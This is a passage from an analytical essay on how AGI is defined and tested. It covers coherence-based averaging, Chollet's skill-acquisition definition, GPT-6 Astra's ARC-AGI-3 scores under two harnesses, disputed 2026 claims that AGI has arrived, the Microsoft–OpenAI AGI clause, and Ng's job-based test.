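That is the main complaint of Fourati (2025). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a family of averages that differ in how far a strength can offset a weakness. The ordinary average adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so one very low score drags down the result. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, penalizes low scores even more. The strictest measure in the family uses only the lowest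 score.

We can see what difference this makes by raising the forgetful system's memory storage score from zero to 1% and comparing it with a system that scores 90% on everything.

| Measure | 100% on nine components, 1% on memory storage | 90% on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90.1% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 63.1% | 90% |
| Harmonic mean | 9.2% | 90% |
| Lowest score | 1% | 90% |

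The ordinary average ranks the forgetful system very slightly higher, and the other measures put it far behind. Fourati doesn't pick one of them. He averages the results over the range from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (He worked from an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's ordinary average was 58%.)

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number he chooses. For a system with nine perfect scores and one zero, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of 25%, while a thousandth gives 50%, and nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between the two.

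Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since many formulas would produce a number close to those results. The comparison also soon became less convincing. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on the same puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), but that score doesn't show that its abilities were balanced.

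Fourati rejects the lowest score as a measure of progress because it changes only when the worst ability improves. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, although GPT-5 can do far more. The lowest score also depends on how finely the examiner divides mental abilities. GPT-5 got 6% out of 10% for auditory processing as a whole but nothing for rhythm or musical judgement, so an examiner who listed those two separately would find two more zeros.

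The more serious problem is how the measure applies to people. A deaf accountant would lose most or all of the points for auditory processing, so judging her by her lowest score would lead to the absurd conclusion that she has almost no general intelligence. If she is perfect at everything else, the ordinary average gives her about 90%, the same as the system that can't remember yesterday. Neither the average nor the lowest score distinguishes between these two very different cases.

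The accountant and the forgetful system differ in how much else depends on the ability each lacks. She can read a transcript of the meeting and then do everything her colleagues do, but the system can't learn her clients' habits unless someone builds it a substitute for memory. Fourati says that general intelligence needs sufficient competence in all *essential* faculties, but no formula can determine from the ten scores which faculties are essential. Someone has to decide what the system should be able to do, and for most people that includes holding down a job, so work can influence even a definition that doesn't mention it.

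### Human-level but not economy-level

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economics out of their definition. They write that it is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. They reject Microsoft and OpenAI's reported profit test because products that are not AGI, such as the iPhone, also earn billions. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

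On this definition, an AGI wouldn't necessarily be able to do all knowledge work. The authors set the standard at one educated person rather than a superhuman combination of everyone's knowledge and skills. A bright graduate can't draft a pension scheme or audit a bank on her first day, but she could learn to do either over some years. That learning depends on storing memories, so the zero for memory storage matters much more than the missing point for musical judgement.

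Aguilera Briones considers it a strength that the definition's ten components came from an existing theory of human abilities, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a favoured system fails. But he also points out that the definition measures breadth as coverage of known domains and does not require a system to apply its abilities in conditions it has never encountered. That ability is central to Chollet's account.

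### Chollet's account of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher Chollet, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, quotes this definition, which is the paper's main one.

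Two hypothetical systems each process 95% of a firm's payslips correctly. One practised on 100,000 payslips from similar firms, while the other read the tax guide and practised on 50. They are equally skilled at payroll, but the second needed far less *experience*, so Chollet would rate it as more intelligent unless its developers had built the tax rules into it. Those rules would count as *prior knowledge*, meaning whatever a system already has when it starts a task. Moving both systems to a country with different taxes would test how well they generalise. The *difficulty of generalising* is how far the new cases differ from those in training, and a system gets more credit for coping with a larger difference.

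Chollet expresses this as a formula that, roughly, divides the difficulty of generalising on each task by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, then averages over the tasks. If two systems master an equally unfamiliar task, the one that needs a quarter as much knowledge and experience scores four times as high on it. But nobody knows how to measure knowledge and experience this way for a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of pages about payroll before anyone gives it a payroll task. Chollet's practical answer is to design tests that need very little knowledge, all of it shared by nearly everyone. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020), a summary of the paper, lists elementary geometry, arithmetic, physics and agency (the idea that some things act on purpose) among the innate abilities that such tests can assume.

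On this view, skill at many jobs doesn't necessarily show much intelligence. ARC Prize calls automating most economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence", because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill. They train the system for each skill, much as MIRI's Kludge AI had a separate program for each task. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), current reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Programming meets both conditions, but there is no exact way to check an attempt to placate an angry supplier, and the model may not know enough about that task either.

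A developer with enough money might still train a system on one job after another, using some substitute where a job's results can't be checked exactly. The system could then reliably do every knowledge job that existed when its training ended. It would meet the requirement that AGI do all knowledge work, at least until new jobs appeared, but by Chollet's definition it might not be especially intelligent.

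In a dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to learning efficiently, though he agrees that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. He seems to be right. An elderly judge may be slow to acquire some skills, taking weeks to learn new software, and still reason about a hard case better than any of her colleagues. Few people would call her unintelligent. Chollet could answer that she is applying old principles to a case she has never seen, which is also generalisation. That answer is plausible, but it requires "acquiring a skill" to cover most of what we mean by thinking.

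### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on Chollet's own tests show how developers can increase a system's skill through built-in knowledge or training data. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The winners of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles. ARC Prize reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97.5% of them in July 2026.

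The foundation doesn't think better reasoning explains all of this rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until little in the real test is unfamiliar. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched colours to the numbers ARC uses for them, although its instructions didn't mention ARC or the numbering. This strongly suggests ARC puzzles were in its training data, but doesn't show how much they helped.

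ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do, what the shapes are and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

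ARC Prize wants the games to test exploration, modelling (working out how the game behaves), goal-setting and planning. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), only completed levels earn credit, moves beyond a human baseline reduce that credit, and later levels count for more. A system can reason for an hour between two moves without losing points, so the score measures how much trial and error it needs, not how much computation it uses.

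ARC Prize says that humans "can solve 100%" of the games, but this doesn't mean that an ordinary person scores 100%. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among testers who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but its estimate and ARC Prize's claim can both be true.

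### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

AI systems were very bad at these games at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software around the model). The model's best published score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

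Memory is most of the explanation. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI had complained about this setup in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

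OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it used "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out provider-specific settings so that comparisons between models are fair. By the time ARC Prize tested Astra, it had adopted a Provider Adapter harness that includes both settings, and it now publishes results for that harness and its original one.

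*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives Astra's scores at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

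Astra did about equally well at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved, but effort mattered a great deal when it wasn't. Oddly, no effort then did better than low effort. The best run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

Only Astra's 62.7% score can be fairly compared with earlier models' scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still enormous.

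The 99.9% score seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person. Nobody wiped the human testers' thoughts after each move, and a firm that bought Astra would have no reason to wipe Astra's. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. An AGI probably could, by taking better notes, but no human tester had to meet that extra demand. Astra's action count also comes from the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort, Astra made fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many on average.

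But a harness can do more than preserve memory. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* notes that a model can receive the game as raw images or as a ready-made summary of the objects on the screen. The summary does part of the player's work and, in Chollet's terms, supplies someone else's prior knowledge. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so a very high score does not require the strongest model. ARC Prize describes nothing in the Provider Adapter that would tell Astra about the games, so the 99.9% is better evidence about Astra than a score from a harness built around the test would be.

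The gap between Astra's two scores is also relevant to the ten-part definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably class compaction as a contortion, since it extends the model's working record but stores nothing permanently. Compaction was enough for a game that most people finish within minutes, but that doesn't show it would be enough for a coordinator's second year on the job.

### Why a perfect score would not settle it

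ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra scored close to perfect on a test built around that definition. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said it was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Business Standard reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. But ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

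The foundation had said at the test's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games are small and closed. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a fixed way to win. "Any skill a human can" acquire includes cross-examining a witness and running a payroll department, and success at a few hundred or even a few thousand abstract levels is a small sample of that range.

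A system may also have trained on similar games. ARC-AGI-3's designers kept the scored games private and tried to make each one unlike the others and unlike existing video games. But 25 demonstration games are public, and a developer could generate thousands more in the same format. We can't tell from a high score how much the system practiced on such games, and on Chollet's definition the amount of practice matters as much as the score.

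ARC Prize describes the gap it measures as a moving target, and it is already considering new tests of open-ended innovation. Changing the tests is less arbitrary than a sceptic might think, because a test can be good at ruling AGI out but poor at ruling it in. When models scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could solve, they plainly did not learn as efficiently as people. A score of 99.9% removes that objection, but it doesn't show whether a model has the skills that the games don't involve.

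### Meetings, reports and vague requests

Under both definitions, office duties are at most uses of the abilities that the definition names. Hendrycks and colleagues say that social skills are spread across their components, with empathy under common sense, reading faces under visual processing, and working out what others believe under reasoning. A meeting would use all of these, plus speech recognition and natural conversation. Reporting to a manager requires writing clearly, for which GPT-5 got full marks, and not making things up, for which it got none of the available 4%.

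A system with a perfect total score might still not be a good colleague. In a meeting, a person follows an argument, notices that the finance director is annoyed, remembers why, and decides to keep quiet, all within seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that real tasks combine several abilities, and some of their tests do too, but few combine them to that extent. Someone also has to give the system every test question. Aguilera Briones observes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't state whether performing when prompted is enough. A coordinator often has to notice, without a prompt, that a supplier hasn't been in touch for days.

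ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a vague request, since the player must work out what the goal is. But the game does have a goal, and the player can tell when a level is complete. Thanki had no such signal to show her who was right when her colleagues disagreed about what the sales rep needed. The player in ARC-AGI-3 also can't ask anyone, though asking is often the most efficient move in an office.

So a system that fails at an office job may still meet these definitions, depending on why it fails. A system that forgets its instructions overnight would fail the ten-part definition too. One that fails because it lacks access to the calendar might still meet both definitions. A system that acts only when instructed might get a full score on the ten components, but it would struggle with ARC-AGI-3, which gives no instructions.

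Chollet's approach covers knowledge work, because every office job is a skill that humans can acquire. An AGI in ARC Prize's sense needn't already know how to do any of these jobs, but it must be able to learn each one about as fast as a person would, much like the teachable machine that Nilsson wanted. If a trainee bookkeeper closes the accounts correctly 97 times in 100 after a year, and a system with the same training gets stuck at 85, it is hard to say that the system has acquired the skill. Yet ARC Prize's definition sets no threshold for how well a system must learn a job. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't provide one either, because it measures how a system handles each game on first meeting it, while a bookkeeper's employer also cares about how well the work is done years later.

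## Claims that AGI has already arrived: GPT-6 Astra and the argument from human limits

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed a press briefing on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He was presenting GPT-6 Astra, which came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He could have applied OpenAI's own definition, which dates from 2018.

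Brockman's other remarks were more cautious. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes The New Stack's account of the briefing, where someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which nobody can test a model against.

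OpenAI did not make the claim in writing. In its launch post, the company calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reports dozens of scores, but does not say that the model is AGI. Business Standard also found no formal claim in the launch materials. The Hindustan Times reports that days earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Siegler thinks Brockman was using it as a marketing term.

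The launch post makes large claims about office work. OpenAI writes that when instructions are vague, Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question if the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, it can ask and carry on with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it makes sensible assumptions about small matters and waits on consequential ones, much as a good assistant does. OpenAI gives examples of this behaviour, but its results tables don't include a score for it.

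### Astra's scores on office work

To meet the Charter's definition, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Three of the tests in OpenAI's launch post are fairly close to ordinary office work.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks by operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
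| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows with several steps, across several applications | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

OpenAI's OSWorld figure for Astra includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not the share of tasks that Astra finished. If Astra got 73% of the way through each of ten tasks, it would score 73%, and its user might have no finished work. It would get the same score by finishing seven tasks and barely starting the other three, which most firms would much prefer. OpenAI also ran only the tasks that work without internet access, and much office work needs it.

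Speed improved more than accuracy did. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, against about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's largest gain was on AutomationBench, where it scored 41.4%, more than double its predecessor's score and above the 31.4% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. AutomationBench is also the test that most resembles the long chains of tools that Sacra's interviewee said still broke. A manager would expect a much higher score from an employee who had been doing the same workflows for a year. On OpenAI's own internal tasks, Astra scored 50.0% in design and 40.9% in data science.

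OpenAI gives no human score for any of these results, so we can't tell from them whether Astra outperforms humans. An ordinary office worker might get 45% or 95% on Agents' Last Exam, so Astra's 59.3% could be better or worse than most people would do. The scores show that Astra is better than earlier models at this kind of work, but not that it meets the Charter's definition.

The scores are also the best that OpenAI obtained at any reasoning-effort setting, and OpenAI warns that the model may behave slightly differently in ChatGPT. After OpenAI revised several published figures, two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes in search of the highest score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports their complaint and also reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.9%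 on the day of the announcement. That change looks fairly innocent, since the two numbers match ARC Prize's results for two effort settings. But a best-of-several score overstates the ordinary performance that a firm buying Astra will get.

Independent results were mixed. Astra scored 61.2 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. Live Science reports that Astra fell in the company's ranking for workplace tasks from 44 occupations and did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support and reasoning over long documents. Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of the index, on which Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place. A model's rank can evidently change with the mix of tests, so the index is poor evidence for or against the claim that AGI has arrived.

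### Huang, Marcus and Forrester

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. It also reports that the critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, which he plainly did. In March, six months before Astra, Huang had already said he thought AGI had effectively arrived, according to Business Standard.

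Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But his first reaction to the model, which gleem quotes in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. According to a summary in the Mexican magazine Expansión, Marcus holds that Astra has made important progress in areas such as programming but still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI, and that high benchmark scores don't show the general ability those definitions require.

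The research and advisory firm Forrester reached the opposite verdict. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with humans and machines, and building its own tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies this definition to Astra. It finds that Astra easily meets the tool-building criterion, because it wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games, but barely meets the learning criterion, because it loses whatever it learns when the run ends. Forrester calls collaboration the "thin leg". Current models can clarify a goal through conversation, though unreliably, and they don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months, or build the shared context that a colleague has.

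Those missing abilities make up much of an office job, so Forrester can only say yes because it asks for very little. Its definition requires a system that acts autonomously across domains, while the first of its four stages requires only that the system act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system at that stage seems to fail the definition it is supposed to be a stage of. Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria a year before Astra, when it couldn't have fitted them to the result. (It also sells advice on the subject, and the post ends by suggesting that clients book a session.)

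Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the ten-part definition, but he based his argument about Astra on ten requirements he had set out in a bet. Forrester thinks several of those requirements describe superintelligence. His complaint would be stronger if someone had scored Astra on the ten-part definition.

The AGI Society, by contrast, concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet show that Astra is AGI. According to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, the society's review separated direct tests of Astra from estimates, results from earlier systems, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. Astra may or may not have the untested abilities. For example, nobody has published a trial in which Astra spends six months in one job, so we don't know whether it would fail.

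### No person can do everything either

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), that AI already had general intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. If they are right, AGI does not require reliable performance across all knowledge work.

The four writers quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* assume that humans have general intelligence, as they think Alan Turing would have. But no human masters every field. A first-rate chemist may know no contract law and be unable to read a balance sheet. People also make mistakes, even in their own subjects. General intelligence, they argue, therefore can't require mastery of everything or freedom from error. They then point to the range of things that current systems do well and conclude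 that these systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". They also criticise sceptics who predict failure just beyond whatever AI has most recently achieved, which they call a "dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

The first half of this argument seems right. If we compare a machine with one person, we can't fail it for being unable to do every knowledge job, because that person would fail too. *A Definition of AGI* also sets its standard at one well-educated adult.

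People in online forums often argue more bluntly that any definition of AGI that excludes most humans must be faulty. Whether it is faulty depends on what the definition is for. No doctor can do everything a general hospital does, but that doesn't make "general hospital" a bad concept. Similarly, someone who wants to know when machines could take over most of the economy's work needs a standard that no individual meets. The Charter's definition is such a standard. It isn't faulty merely because any individual would fail it, though it would be faulty as an account of what it takes to have a general mind.

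*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, objects that the comment's authors slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. The slip matters because people associate much more with the term "AGI". Investors or employees who hear that AGI has arrived are likely to think of the Charter and of jobs. An argument that language models have the same broad kind of intelligence as people wouldn't establish anything about either.

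Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a longer reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill, often one that developers have trained for, and shows little about flexibility or reliability when conditions change. They add that the same behaviour can have very different causes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and the pigeons could then sort new ones, but this didn't show that the pigeons could reason about people.

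Their most useful example for office work is a study comparing how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same final ratings as the people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a firm answer. A manager who saw only the ratings would think the two equally good, and might not notice the difference until a model gave a confident but wrong answer about a doubtful supplier.

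Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a survey in which only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns. Both depend on adoption as well as ability. They also say that language models' proofs of open mathematical problems mostly recombine known techniques. That claim became harder to defend in September, when OpenAI reported that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best bound of 240, and had improved part of another bound that had stood for more than 80 years. Those proofs may also recombine known techniques, but so do many proofs by mathematicians.

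### All jobs now, or any job after training

The argument from human limits relies on the fact that no person can do every job. But it matters at least as much that most people can learn many different jobs, and that most who hold a job can do it dependably.

A 40-year-old accountant who has never done any other job can't draft a patent application or run a marketing campaign today. She could have trained for either at 22, and she could probably still retrain for one of them now. She closes her firm's accounts every month, and the firm doesn't have anyone redo them. We call her generally intelligent because of what she could learn and how she copes with the unexpected, and hardly at all because of how many jobs she can already do.

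"Can do all jobs now" and "can do any one job after training" are therefore very different requirements. The first requires a system to have every skill at once, while the second allows it to lack nearly all of them, as long as it could learn whichever one a firm needed, as Nilsson's teachable machine would. Chen and colleagues' argument rules out the first requirement, since no human meets it, but barely affects the second.

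"Any one job" is nearly the right standard, but taken literally it also asks too much. Many capable people could never become actuaries or simultaneous interpreters, however long they trained. A fair comparison with an individual would require a system to learn *many* jobs, one at a time over months or a few years, and to do them about as dependably as the people who hold them.

Astra's profile is almost the reverse of the accountant's. It can attempt nearly any office task straight away, and in a single afternoon it would get further than she would with a patent application, a campaign and a set of accounts. It can make some progress in more fields than any human can. But the published results don't show that it can do one job dependably for a year, and its score of 41.4% on multi-step workflows gives some reason to doubt that it can. Anyone who cites human limits to defend the claim that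 AGI has arrived should also accept a comparison with humans on dependability.

Who does the training also matters. The accountant would learn a new job largely by doing it, with a few corrections from colleagues. If developers are allowed to "buy" the skill with training data, in ARC Prize's phrase, the system can eventually learn almost any job that has enough examples. But Forrester's remark that Astra's learning ends with the run is a serious objection if we require the system to learn as an employee does, from the people it works with.

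Ben Thompson, who interviewed Brockman for Stratechery, asked him whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman replied that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs, not whether its memory sits inside the model or in a scratchpad of written notes. He said that notes had gone "unreasonably far". OpenAI has extended the method for Astra, which can keep notes in Codex during long tasks and search its earlier work for details missing from the notes.

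But Brockman also said that Astra performed worse when given some of the instructions that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written over the year to show its models how the company does things. He takes this as a sign that Astra finds better approaches on its own, and he may well be right. But it also suggests that instructions that help one model can hinder the next. A firm that had spent two years building up notes for its AI coordinator might have to check which of them still helped after each upgrade, whereas a human coordinator's experience doesn't normally need such regular review.

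### Jagged AGI, and an investor's version

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI at work, proposed a middle position in *On Jagged AGI* (2025). He was writing about OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which are far weaker than Astra. He used "Jagged AGI" to describe AI that is superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but unreliable enough that an expert often has to work out where it can be trusted. In one example, he altered a well-known riddle about a surgeon so that there was nothing to solve, and o3 gave the stock answer anyway.

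The idea fits the scores above rather well, because a model can saturate a test of research mathematics and still fail at more than half of a set of business workflows. It is also consistent with the correct part of the argument from human limits, which is that people's abilities are uneven too. But human unevenness is usually easier to predict. A tax lawyer who knows nothing about criminal law will generally say so, and her employer could have guessed it from her CV. A jagged system can fail at an easy task after succeeding at a hard one, so a manager can't infer much from its past successes. When nobody knows which pieces of work are bad, an expert has to check all of them.

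Mollick's label lets us say both that a jagged system is AGI and that it isn't, which is both its appeal and its weakness. Under the Charter's wording, a jagged system would fail wherever experts must keep directing it, because it wouldn't be "highly autonomous". It does much better under the *Nature* comment's standard.

The venture capital firm Sequoia made a less guarded claim in *2026: This is AGI*, from January 2026. Its partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, and said that agents able to work on a problem over a long period already had it, at least functionally. Their example was an agent that looks for someone to fill a vacancy, abandons leads that don't work out and drafts the first message to the best candidate. This is real knowledge work, and figuring out what to do next is a large part of most office jobs. But the definition leaves open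 which things the system must figure out, how often it must succeed and how much help it may have. A bright ten-year-old could therefore meet it, as could many systems too unreliable to run a payroll unsupervised.

Sequoia has invested in OpenAI, and its partners were addressing founders who might build companies on such agents and seek funding for them. The partners could still be right, and unlike Jensen Huang, they offered a definition. But given their financial interest, their announcement adds no evidence beyond the examples in it.

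### The clause that made AGI a legal term

For some years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a large financial stake in how AGI was defined. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes the "AGI clause" in their original agreement, which would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. The reported test was $100 billion in profits, which accountants could verify.

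In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). In its announcement, Microsoft didn't mention the profit threshold, name the experts or give a definition for them to apply. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) set out new terms that don't refer to AGI.

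| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", with a cap on the total |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's API through Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended, as OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
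| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would have gained from a loose definition of AGI and Microsoft from a strict one. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so a successful declaration of AGI would have saved it $2 billion for every $10 billion it earned. The companies could have ended up in a legal dispute over whether AGI has to cope with vague requests or do a job for months without supervision.

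Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company for its customers, reads the phrase about technology progress as ending the AGI condition. Brockman evidently agrees, since the blog Tech Trenches quotes him as saying at the briefing that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The blog counts 129 days between the amendment and his welcome to the AGI era, and presents the timing as significant.

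The timing suggests that "AGI" had become an easier word to use, but it doesn't support a simple financial explanation. The amendment removed OpenAI's clearest financial reason to declare AGI, because its payments to Microsoft now continue whether or not it does. It also removed the need to convince the panel. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration in September would have gone to the panel, whose members would have had to agree on what AGI means before they could use Astra's scores.

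## Tests that put the system in a job: Ng's and Mann's proposals

The panel in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft would have had no standard test to apply. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" among the many that researchers have proposed since Turing's. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test, saying in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026) that the word "general" probably rules one out.

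Andrew Ng and Benjamin Mann have each suggested testing whether a system can do office work by giving it something like an office job. Ng would have a judge compare the system with a skilled person, while Mann would let an employer decide whether to keep it.

### Ng's secret job

Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed his "Turing-AGI Test" in a New Year letter, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject can do entirely through that computer, and doesn't reveal the job to the subject in advance.

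In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback throughout. Ng compares this to what a firm might expect of a remote worker with a fully equipped computer but no webcam. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng's test comes close to measuring whether a system can learn a job and then do it dependably, but it takes days rather than years, which limits the jobs a judge can choose. A person can learn to take calls about broadband faults in two days, but nobody can learn to price a pension scheme that quickly. To test actuarial work, a judge would have to compare the system with a qualified actuary. The result would show whether the system already has the skill, but not whether it can learn it. Ng doesn't say which of these he mainly wants to know.

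His pass rule is also looser than his definition. Ng thinks it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and he says the public expects it to do most or all knowledge work. Taken literally, his rule would pass a system that was good at one call-centre job. He presumably relies on the judge's freedom to choose the job. If it could be any job, a developer has to prepare the system for all of them. But the test would still show only how well the system does the jobs the judge picked.

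### Why Ng doesn't want a fixed benchmark

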